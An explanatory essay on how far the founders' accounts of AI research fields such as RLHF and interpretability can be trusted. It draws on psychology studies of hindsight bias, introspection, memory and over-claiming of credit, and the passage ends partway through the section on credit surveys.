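# How Reliable Are Researchers' Accounts of Why Their Fields Took Off?

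## What founders' accounts say, and what would make them true

Interviewers, prize committees and historians often ask the people who started a line of research how it began and why it grew. The answers are retrospective accounts, which are statements a participant makes after the events about how or why a piece of research, or a whole field, came about. In artificial intelligence (AI), a common account is that the founders did the work because they worried about the safety of AI, and the rest of the field followed them. Other researchers dispute this. To assess such an account, a reader has to work out what the speaker is claiming and what must have happened for it to be true.

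Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a clear example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. He was discussing mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In the *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he calls his colleague Chris Olah "the co-founder of the field". He says Anthropic assigned a team to the subject early on, and that the work had no commercial use for three or four years. According to him, the company did it "because we think it's a way to make models safer", and other companies then started doing it too.

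### Four claims in one sentence

A founder's account can contain four claims, and each needs different facts to be true. A motive claim is that certain researchers did the work for a stated reason, here to make models safer. It is true if that reason moved them at the time, whatever they went on to achieve. A priority claim is that they were first, which one earlier paper by somebody else can disprove. A growth claim is that something in particular, such as the founders' example, made the field expand. It is true only if newcomers joined because of it. A counterfactual claim is that without the founders, the field would have come later, stayed smaller or never existed. Speakers seldom state this claim outright, but listeners tend to infer it, because "the field followed us" sounds as if the field would otherwise have stayed where it was.

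An invented case shows that a founder's claim about her motive can be true while the other three claims are false. In 2010 an engineer at a car maker begins to study why cameras misread road signs in fog. Her notebook from that spring records her fear that a car will kill someone. Eight years later the subject has its own conference and five hundred papers a year, and she tells an interviewer that her team did it for safety and the field followed. The notebook supports her claim about motive. But a group in Osaka had published the same method in 2008, in a journal she never read. The field grew after a phone company released a million free photographs of bad weather and began hiring, and hardly any of the new authors had heard of her. The company had started collecting the photographs in 2009 for reasons unrelated to her work, so the field would have grown at the same time and to the same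 size without her. She may still sincerely believe all four claims.

A growth claim can also be true when the counterfactual claim is false. Suppose all the newcomers joined because they had read the engineer's paper. Her growth claim would be true, but if the Osaka group was about to present the same method to the same audience, her absence might have delayed the field by only a year.

A claim about motives covers only the people it names. Amodei says some other companies took up interpretability because they found Anthropic's work inspiring, and some because they did not want to look less responsible than Anthropic. He also describes telling new recruits, many of whom were attracted by interpretability, to let the companies they had turned down know why. If he is right, these companies took up interpretability in good part because they were competing for staff and reputation. The claim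 that worry about safety drove the field would then be true of the founders but only indirectly true of those who came after.

He made a similar pair of claims at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about responsible scaling policies, which are a company's published rules for tightening security as its models become more dangerous. He said Anthropic was the first to have one and that the other companies all followed within a few months. Publication dates can show whether Anthropic was first, but not whether the other companies acted because of it.

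### The origin of an idea and the take-off of a field

Priority claims are about an idea's origin, when somebody first has or publishes it, while growth claims are about take-off, when a line of research gains many new papers, people and funds. Origin and take-off can be years apart, and different people can be responsible for them. When TIME introduced the researcher Paul Christiano as one of the principal architects of a method for training AI on people's judgements, he pointed to others, especially in robotics, who had worked on learning goals from people.

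Fields also take off for reasons that no founder controls. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the yearly number had been rising since 2016. They attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which most current AI is based, but they assumed this link and did not test it. It is still a serious alternative to any founder's explanation, because once a technology is widely used, papers on its faults will multiply whether or not anyone has set an example.

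Founders also know more about how their field began than about how it took off. They know when they had the idea and whom they had read. They see the later growth mostly through the people who wrote to them, visited or applied for a job, and these are the people they influenced.

### Three lines of AI research

The dispute over the role of safety concerns three lines of research in particular.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. People compare or rank several of the model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict how much people will like a new output. The first model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that, for complex language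 tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one, and RLHF exploits this.

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes. These inputs are called adversarial examples. One might be a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to name the wrong object. Researchers build attacks, train models to withstand them and measure how often the attacks still work. Before measuring, they specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in what Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as a threat model.

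Interpretability aims to show how a model gets from its input to its output. Older methods mostly marked which parts of the input mattered most. Mechanistic interpretability examines the steps between input and output and looks for a causal explanation. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a direction inside one layer of a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei recounted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when they strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question.

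### What "safety" can mean

Whether any of this was "for safety" depends on the word, which people use in at least three ways.

"AI safety" can mean preventing catastrophe. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the field to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about future machines far more capable than people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many researchers and organisations still define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, though many would probably accept a broader definition if offered one.

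Safety can mean dependable products. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this older engineering sense to infrastructure and defence systems, where reliability and robustness became basic requirements. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that a reliable model does not make a system safe, because safety also depends on everything around the model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly criticizes developers who treat a system as safe once it does what they intended.

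Safety can also mean protection from attackers, which Lin and colleagues prefer to call security. They illustrate the difference with a message sent down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage. But a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a secret key to guard against forgery. Some researchers don't make this distinction and place adversarial robustness under safety.

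The field looks quite different depending on which meaning is used. In the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which is a matter of dependability, and work on attacks formed its own cluster. But their search underrepresents the catastrophe sense, because it relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers and left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of that discussion takes place.

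Two longtime adversarial robustness researchers could say "we did it for safety" and "safety had nothing to do with it" without contradicting each other. The first may be thinking of cars that misread road signs, while the second may mean that nobody in the lab was worried about superintelligence. Nobody can check a claim about motive until the speaker says which kind of safety they mean.

### Where founders give their accounts

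Journalists usually interview researchers once their subject has become news, often years after the work. TIME interviewed Christiano after he had left OpenAI, which he joined in 2017 and where he worked on RLHF, and it condensed and edited his answers. The speaker gains a public reputation, but his caveats may be cut in editing. Later press reports may only repeat what a founder has already said. When Fortune (2025) reported Amodei's remark that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, readers got the claim from the same source again.

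Podcasts let the speaker talk at greater length, again often years after the events, and usually no rival is there to object. The speaker may have a company to promote. Amodei told his story about interpretability in reply to a question about what it takes to win against OpenAI, Google and other competitors. Credit can also be unwelcome. The Dwarkesh Podcast advertised its *Paul Christiano* episode with the question of whether he regrets inventing RLHF. Someone who expects blame for an invention has a reason to play down his part in it or stress his good intentions.

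People who dispute a recorded conversation tend to do so afterwards, and they too rely on memory. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, said in a conversation among the company's leaders that other laboratories had cloned its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, "almost immediately". Commenters on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a LessWrong post with excerpts, disputed this. One had worked on a team outside Anthropic and recalled that all three leading companies began testing for dangerous capabilities in the summer of 2022, and that the idea apparently came from that team. Although the events were only a few years old, the commenter then wondered whether a recent Anthropic hire might have been the real source, and withdrew the suggestion when another reader pointed out that the person was hired later.

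A blog retrospective has no interviewer. Its author chooses when to write and what to cover, and can look up old emails and link to them or leave them out. Many such authors are also advocates. Amodei presents an essay on his own website as a case for interpretability and for helping it "win the race", and any history in an essay like that is there to support the argument.

Archived oral histories are the most carefully prepared of these forms. A historian records an interview, transcribes it and deposits the transcript for other scholars. Good (2017), in *Gathering the human stories of science*, allows at least thirty hours of preparation for each interview. The interviewee may edit the transcript, remove a passage that is too harsh on a colleague or require the archive to withhold it for some years. These interviews often take place late in life, when the interviewee's career is no longer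 at stake but their place in history is. The physicist Niels Bohr was 77 and weak when historians interviewed him in 1962, and he died the day after the fifth session.

Historians treat interviews as raw material. *Five perspectives on interviewing* (Bärwolff, Russell and colleagues, 2011) mentions several "inventors" of packet switching, or sending data in small separate blocks, whose interviews conflict. One coauthor, the internet pioneer David Walden, most trusted a book by the journalist Katie Hafner because she had made the participants reconcile their differing memories. He distrusted another book that drew on television interviews because the people in it had no chance to correct themselves. His experience suggests that the interviewer's profession matters less than whether anyone confronts the speaker with other people's versions.

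A committee invites a scientist to give an award lecture after it has decided who deserves the credit, often decades after the work. Casper (2007), in *In Praise of Carbon, In Praise of Science*, analyses three Nobel lectures as ceremonial speech, the branch of rhetoric concerned with praise. *Give science and peace a chance* (2019) covers the shorter Nobel banquet speeches by science laureates from 1901 to 2018 and finds that most of them exalt science as a profession. A laureate is free to be generous to colleagues but has little reason to use the occasion to reopen the question of who was first.

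The historical section of a survey paper is less impersonal than it looks, because survey writers choose which earlier work to present as leading to their own. Wilson argues in *Science's Imagined Pasts* that scientists write history as part of doing science. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces RLHF to several once-separate fields and, further back, to Aristotle on preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats the passage almost word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm that history. Such sections also contain little about why people did the work. Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) found in *Opening Pandora's Box* that scientists described their laboratory practice differently in interviews and in research papers, and that the papers largely left out the personal and accidental side.

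Parts of a story can stay much the same for years. Atkinson's *Narrative stability in interview accounts* compares two sets of interviews with members of one genetics group, the first from soon after the group published its discovery and the second from fifteen years later. Different researchers conducted each set, yet the members described some episodes in strikingly similar ways. They may have remembered the events well, but they may also have settled on a version within weeks of the discovery and kept telling it.

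## Experiments and follow-up studies on how people recall past judgements and reasons

If a research group has told the same mistaken story for fifteen years, more interviews won't expose the mistake, because they will only collect the story again. Psychologists avoid this problem by recording what people think before anyone knows the outcome and asking them about it afterwards. In other experiments, they control the cause of a choice and compare it with the reason the chooser gives. The subjects were mostly students, shoppers and online volunteers, and the delay was usually minutes, weeks or months. None of the subjects were founders of scientific fields, so readers have to judge how far the findings apply to founders.

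### Judging the past once the ending is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was and to misremember what they thought beforehand. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first tested how people judge foreseeability. He gave students in Israel 150-word descriptions of events they were unlikely to know much about: the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. Each description came with four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

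One group read only the description and estimated how probable each outcome was. Four other groups read the same description plus a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. For three of these groups, the sentence was false. Fischhoff assigned the students to groups at random, so apart from chance, only the extra sentence could make the groups' answers differ.

English-speaking students who had not read an ending gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff could make across the events, students rated an outcome as more probable if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This increase roughly doubled the odds and was largest for the most surprising endings.

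The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. One sentence about the war said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who knew no ending rated its relevance 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while classmates who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, presumably because caution now seemed to help explain the victory. Someone who knows that a field grew large can do the same with its early years, picking out the one workshop that led to further work and overlooking four that did not.

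Raising an estimate after hearing the result can be reasonable. As Fischhoff conceded, someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned a little about how such wars go. He therefore told a further 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know the ending. Another 94 students had to guess other students' answers. Those who knew an ending overestimated the foresight of students who didn't by 8.7 points. A founder who says that everybody in the field could see what was coming is making the same kind of guess about colleagues.

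### Remembered forecasts

These students had no earlier opinion of their own to remember, but those in a second experiment did. Before President Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union in May, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, the researchers asked the students, who had not known they would be asked again, to recall the probabilities they had given. If they had forgotten one, they were to put what they would have said at the time. Each student then marked which of the events had, as far as they knew, taken place.

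About three-quarters of the students mostly erred upward when recalling the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after a gap of two weeks and 84 percent after three months or more, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened. Only 57 percent mostly erred downward on these, which is close enough to half to be chance.

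Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers for events that students believed had happened. According to that line, students who had given an event a 20 percent chance later remembered giving it about 61 percent. So a scientist who privately gave a project a 20 percent chance might sincerely recall, after it worked, having thought it would probably work. Across all events, whether or not they had happened, the remembered numbers followed the original ones quite closely. The students partly remembered what they wrote but shifted it towards what they later learned.

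Only 53 percent of the students who made forecasts were in class for the second questionnaire, and the researchers reached some of the others by post. The instructions also allowed students to work out answers they couldn't remember, so the results mix memory with reconstruction. This matters less here than it would elsewhere, because interviewees who can't quite remember do much the same. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the forecasts mattered little to the students. A scientist who commits five years to a problem has more reason to remember how likely success seemed than a student has to remember fifteen percentages written down in a statistics class.

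### How strong hindsight bias is

Researchers have pooled the many later experiments twice. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 65 percent of people who know an outcome would rate it more likely than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had pooled 122 studies and called the effect small. Their correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 result.

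Both teams found that hindsight bias is larger for almanac questions, such as the length of a river, than for real events and case histories, and founders' accounts are about real events. But experimenters who tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, get smaller effects. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. So a founder who begins an interview by acknowledging hindsight bias is probably no less subject to it.

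Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60, well above the pooled estimates. Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preregistered study *Hindsight Bias*, failed with 431 Brazilians. Their main comparisons found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't, although pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, with a margin of uncertainty that excluded zero. The third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also failed. Both failed attempts combined the experiment with a study of depressive symptoms and reported their results in nearly the same words, so they may be reports of one experiment.

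Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments once they have heard them. They found an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Together, these studies make it hard to doubt that the bias exists, but its size varies a great deal with the people and the task, and on real events it is moderate at most.

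Hindsight bias may have little to do with vanity. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the pattern of results pointed to how people process information rather than to what they want to be true. In 1975 Fischhoff proposed that people fit an outcome into everything else they know about a subject as soon as they hear it, and can't separate it out afterwards. If so, even a modest founder with nothing to gain will remember a field's early days as more promising than they felt at the time.

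### Whether people know their own reasons

People can be wrong about their reasons for a choice even soon after making it. In their famous review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause and report it. This report is often correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but an outsider with the same common sense could have guessed the same cause.

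In their best-known demonstration, the experimenters posed as market researchers in a shop and asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to the summary in *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position of the stockings.

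Nisbett and Wilson also collected experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their account of themselves did not. In one, by Valins and Ray, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The experimenters controlled the sound and kept it steady whenever a snake appeared. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were meaningless. The two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were.

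Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, and had used some unsuitable statistics. A philosopher's reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they mistake what introspection is supposed to report on. A shopper who says that she liked the knit may be telling the truth about what she was thinking. She doesn't know that she would have thought the same about whichever pair lay on the right, but that is a fact about causes, and she could learn it only by comparing herself with other shoppers.

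A founder of a field may know that she was worried about accidents when she chose her subject, but not know that she would have chosen it anyway because her supervisor had the data and the grant. If she says this worry was her motive, she is partly right, but her account is not reliable evidence of whether it changed her choice.

Experiments on choice blindness secretly switch a person's choice and then ask the person to explain it. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in a few trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made, and sometimes praised a feature, such as earrings,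 that only the rejected face had.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of reasons people gave after a swap with that of ordinary reasons and found very few differences. So a listener can't rely on the fluency or detail of an explanation to tell whether it is true. This makes interviews harder to interpret, because a vivid reason can sound remembered even when it isn't.

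These results do not show that people invent all their reasons. A participant who is holding a photograph and is asked why she chose it can describe the face in front of her, and she has no cause to suspect a trick. The reasons people gave for faces they really had chosen may have been accurate. The choice was also between strangers, took seconds and had no consequences. An engineer would notice if an interviewer attributed someone else's career to her, though she might accept a slightly different account of why she entered her own.

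The best evidence that people do know their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 Americans in all. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed on nine features such as size or quality of plot. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each person had given to each feature. Participants separately reported the weights they thought they had used.

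The two sets of weights matched closely. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is a perfect match. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without these people the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices guessed that person's weights less accurately than the person reported them, which counts against the idea that people only infer their reasons as an outsider would. Morris and colleagues add that only 40 percent of participants weighed all the features in the textbook way. They say earlier researchers had assumed everyone did, and so had probably underrated people's self-knowledge.

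Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the features. Those who had used a given mental shortcut were only about twice as likely to report using it as those who had not. Other experiments compared what people said about their motives with preferences inferred from their behaviour towards others. These reports were also accurate on the whole, but people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. This is a reason to be careful with researchers' claims that they were motivated by safety, since safety is a respectable motive.

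All of these participants gave their reports soon after choosing, and the experimenters had listed the possible reasons for them. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to get worse as an event receded, because it becomes harder to recall accurately. But plausible causes stay plausible, and a founder's reason can become more plausible over time. For example, someone who says today that he studied neural networks for safety reasons gives a reason that any listener will recognise, whether or not he or they would have thought of it when he started.

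### Remembering an earlier self

People also misremember how they used to see themselves, and the direction of the error depends on whether they believe they have changed. In *Getting what you want by revising what you had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had signed up for a study skills course. All the students first rated their own skills. Conway and Ross then randomly assigned some to take the course immediately and put the rest on a waiting list. After the course, they asked both groups to recall their first ratings.

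Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower beforehand than they had, which made it seem that they had improved. Students on the waiting list made no consistent error. The marks of those who took the course did not improve, but months later they remembered them as better than they were. They had expected the course to help, and when it didn't, they could keep that belief only by remembering their starting point as worse than it was.

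The students' mistakes may have a more innocent explanation. A student who learns what good notes look like may realise how bad her own were, and this may change how she remembers her old rating. Some students may also have wanted to be polite about the course. Either way, anyone relying on their recollections would be misled. But a course of a few weeks is a small thing to remember, and since these students had hoped to improve, the result may not hold for people who don't care whether they have improved.

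When people don't notice that their opinions have changed, they make the opposite error and recall their past opinions as matching their present ones. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so shifted towards the view they had argued for, which is a common result. When asked to recall the opinion they had given in a questionnaire a week earlier, these students said it was the same as their current one. A control group recalled its earlier opinions without difficulty.

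A founder who tells the history of a field as progress will tend to remember fewer people working on the problem in the early days, and less understanding of it, than there were. Founders can also tend to remember today's concern as their original one if they think "I have always cared about this." This second error is more serious for claims about motive, because a researcher who started on interpretability out of curiosity and came to worry about safety over ten years may never have noticed the reason changing.

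### Chief executives and their firms' strategies

Unlike these people, the company chief executives in Golden (1992), *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, were describing consequential decisions of their own. The study became the centre of a dispute over how far researchers can use such recollections. Golden asked the executives to report their firms' current strategies, and two years later he asked them to recall those strategies. He could then compare each recollection with the same person's earlier report, which he had validated.

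Fifty-eight percent of the recollections did not agree with the earlier report. Golden thought the errors were systematic, and suggested that the executives had forgotten or were trying to present their past behaviour in a good light. He concluded that researchers could not simply assume that retrospective accounts of strategy are reliable. This at first seems alarming for anyone who reads founders' accounts, because executives have thought hard about their strategy and discussed it with many people, and these were recalling it after only two years.

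Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) reexamined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and found the situation "not so dire". They argued that retrospective reports are usable if the measure that produces them is reliable and valid enough. A reliable measure gives the same answer when nothing has changed, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to. If the questionnaire is unreliable, two answers can differ even when the person's memory is perfect.

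An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a questionnaire describes four kinds of strategy and asks executives to tick the one that fits their firm. The descriptions are vague, so executives tick the right one only 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. They answer twice on the same day, and the second answer is independent of the first. Both answers will be right 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and both will be the same wrong description about 5 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3). The other 59 percent of pairs will disagree, which is almost exactly Golden's figure, even though none of the executives has forgotten anything.

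If executives ticked the right description 90 percent of the time on a better questionnaire, only 19 percent of pairs would disagree, and most of the 58 percent would need some other explanation. Golden had also validated the earlier reports. If all of them were correct, even the vague questionnaire would produce only 40 percent disagreement, and memory or self-flattery would have to account for the remaining 18 points. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same executives the same questionnaire twice within a few days and subtracting the disagreement between the two sets of answers from the total.

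Golden replied to Miller and colleagues the same year in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* (1997). He wrote that they had not fully represented important aspects of his research and had compared it inappropriately with other studies. He also rejected their suggestion that he had discouraged people from using retrospective data, arguing that recent researchers had continued to use it, perhaps with more precautions.

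Golden's observation that the errors were systematic supports him to some extent, since random ticking would not consistently make firms look better. But some executives may have changed their minds, rather than forgotten or flattered their firms. An executive who called her firm bold one year may have watched her competitors for two more and decided that it had been cautious all along. Her second answer would contradict her first and might well be more accurate. Golden's 58 percent is best read as a rate of disagreement, and bad memory explains an unknown part of it.

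Interviews with founders are also unreliable, usually more so than questionnaires. A researcher who answers yes to "Did you do it because of safety?" in one interview and no in another may have understood "safety" differently each time. Two conflicting statements by the same founder are therefore weak evidence of a failing memory unless someone has checked that the founder was answering the same question both times.

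### What people remember correctly

In *The Truth Is Out There* (2020), Nicholas Diamond, Michael Armson and Brian Levine tested memory for real experiences instead of designing an experiment to produce errors, as psychologists who study errors naturally do. Younger and older adults went through events whose details could be checked, and days to years later the researchers asked them to describe freely what they remembered. They had forgotten most of the details, and forgetting increased with age and delay. But 93 to 95 percent of the details they did mention were correct, and this accuracy varied little with age or delay. Memory researchers whom the team surveyed had expected far more errors.

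*From Individual Memories to Oral History* (Bernstein, Nourkova and Loftus, 2008) describes a study of Dutch people's memories of a cargo plane that hit an apartment building in Amsterdam in 1992. Television showed the fire and the rescue, but no crew had filmed the crash. When the researchers asked people in one experiment whether they had seen the film of the plane hitting the building, 66 percent said yes. Many went on to describe it, for example saying that the plane hit the building horizontally, when in fact it came down almost vertically.

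Differences in who supplied the details explain much of the conflict. Diamond and his colleagues let people choose what to mention, and people leave out what they aren't sure of. In the Dutch study, the question contained the false detail. When Swedish researchers used a similar question about the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in 1994, 38 percent of people claimed to have seen a film that didn't exist. The figure rose to 76 percent when someone secretly working for the researchers had just exclaimed that of course they remembered it. A founder's unprompted memory of a conversation in a particular office deserves more trust than a "yes" to an interviewer who asks when the worry about superintelligence began.

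What people mentioned in the 2020 study was also mostly the kind of thing others could have seen or heard, unlike motives, forecasts and causes. People often supply causes for themselves. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Hannigan and Reinitz in which people saw slides of a woman shopping and then one of oranges scattered on the floor. Many later believed they had also seen a slide of her taking an orange from the bottom of the pile. There was no such slide, and they had filled in the cause from its effect. People who had seen only her hand on the orange rarely made the reverse mistake of remembering the mess. Anyone who explains why a field took off also starts from a known effect.

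### From two years to forty

Founders look back much further than these subjects did. Golden's executives recalled events from two years earlier, and the Nixon forecasters from less than one. A scientist in an interview may be recalling the start of a project five to forty years ago, and Thomas Kuhn asked physicists about even older work. The Nixon forecasters' recall seems to have got worse over a few months, but nobody can extrapolate that decline over decades. People forget fastest soon after an event and more slowly later, so a memory that has survived the first year may not be much worse after the tenth.

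For the same reason, it would be wrong to apply the percentages to founders and say that 58 percent of them misremember their strategy, or that their recalled confidence is 10.8 points too high. Founders differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make their recall more accurate or less. They are recalling choices that shaped their lives, often argued over with colleagues who were there, and they may have letters or notebooks to consult. But they have also told the story many times, to audiences who preferred some versions to others, and unlike students filling in a questionnaire, they stand to gain or lose credit by their answers.

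The direction of these errors should carry over to researchers' accounts better than their size. In repeated experiments, people's recollections shifted towards what they knew or believed when asked, such as the outcome of a trip, their present opinion or the value of a course they had taken. A founder who now leads a safety organisation is therefore more likely to overstate an early concern with safety than to understate it, while a founder who has since come to think such worries foolish is more likely to understate it. This kind of error can't explain a recollection that goes against what the speaker now believes.

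On this evidence, founders' claims about their motives are more reliable than one might fear. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to report correctly when the real cause of their behaviour was both noticeable and plausible. A worry that a founder discussed every week for three years was certainly noticeable. The founder is much less reliable on how much the worry mattered compared with curiosity, a supervisor's interests or a convenient dataset, even though Morris and colleagues found that people could weigh such influences well minutes after a choice. The founder's date for when the worry began is also doubtful, because people who change their minds gradually don't notice it happening.

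Claims about why a field grew rely on the kinds of recall that did worst in these studies. The speaker knows the outcome, has to supply its cause, and can't set the outcome aside when judging how likely it looked beforehand. For a counterfactual claim, the speaker has to imagine the alternative rather than remember it, because it never happened. After Fischhoff's students read how a story ended, they rated the other endings less likely, even when the ending they had read was false.

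## Surveys of how scientists and teams divide credit

A founder with a perfect memory could still misjudge how much of the work was hers. Psychologists test for this by separately asking each member of a group what share of the joint work they did, then adding up the answers. If the total exceeds 100 percent, the group is over-claiming.

Suppose a paper's first author says she did 45 percent of the work, and her three coauthors say they did 35, 30 and 25 percent. The claims add up to 135 percent, so at least one is too high, but we can't tell which from the total. If all four exaggerated in the same proportion, their true shares were about 33, 26, 22 and 19 percent, and nobody overstated their share by more than 12 points. But the first author may have been exactly right, in which case her coauthors did 55 percent of the work between them and claimed 90.

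*Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) gives a real example from the Beatles song "Eleanor Rigby". John Lennon claimed 70 percent of the lyrics, while Paul McCartney claimed 80 percent of the credit for the song. Most Beatles scholars think Lennon was the one exaggerating, but they could not have worked that out from the 150 percent total alone.

### Asking authors, students and museum visitors

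In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples about household work such as shopping and child care. According to Schroeder, the spouses' claimed shares added up to 103 percent on average. Husbands and wives were just as likely to overestimate their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, so vanity is an unlikely explanation.

For *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (2006), Caruso, Epley and Bazerman wrote to 484 researchers who had coauthored 145 articles on organisational behaviour, each with three to six authors, and 197 replied. Some stated only their own share of the work. Others first wrote down their coauthors' initials, thought about what each had done and estimated everybody's share. To compare papers of different sizes, Caruso and colleagues multiplied each person's claimed share by the number of authors,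 so that an equal share counted as 100 percent and 30 percent of a four-author paper counted as 120. The average was 140 percent for those who estimated only their own share and 123 percent for the others.

Caruso and colleagues warn against reading the 140 percent total as 40 points of over-claiming, because first authors, who usually do the most, answered far more often than fourth authors. Their figures for each position in the author list allow a fairer check. Among those who thought only of themselves, first authors claimed 60 percent on average, second authors 38 and third authors 30, which adds up to 128 percent even without a fourth author. Among those who considered their coauthors before answering, the same sum is 114 percent. So unless the respondents had done an unusually large share of the work, they did over-claim, and thinking about their coauthors removed about half of the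 excess.

Ten years later, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that larger groups would over-claim more, because each member has more of other people's work to overlook. They began by reanalysing the survey of authors. Schroeder reports totals of 205 percent for papers with three authors and nearly 261 percent for papers with six. The increase with group size is informative, but the totals themselves are much too high to be sums of what real coauthors said, because they rest on estimates of what first authors would claim, and first authors claim the most.

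In their second study, 699 MBA students on a negotiations course answered six questions about their part in their study groups. *Why teams think they're giving 140 percent* (Chicago Booth Review, 2018) reports that the claims in some groups of eight or more added up to over 140 percent. Eight people reach 140 percent if each claims only 17.5 percent of the work instead of an equal share of 12.5. Schroeder told Medical Xpress (2016) that people were surprised by the over-claiming and thought their own reports were accurate.

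The reasons students and authors had ended up in large or small groups might have affected how much credit they claimed, so the third study randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as possible in a minute, then estimated their share of the team's total. The members' estimates added up to an average of 104 percent in teams of three and nearly 114 percent in teams of six. The visitors had little reason to boast, since few people's self-respect depends on squeezing a handgrip.

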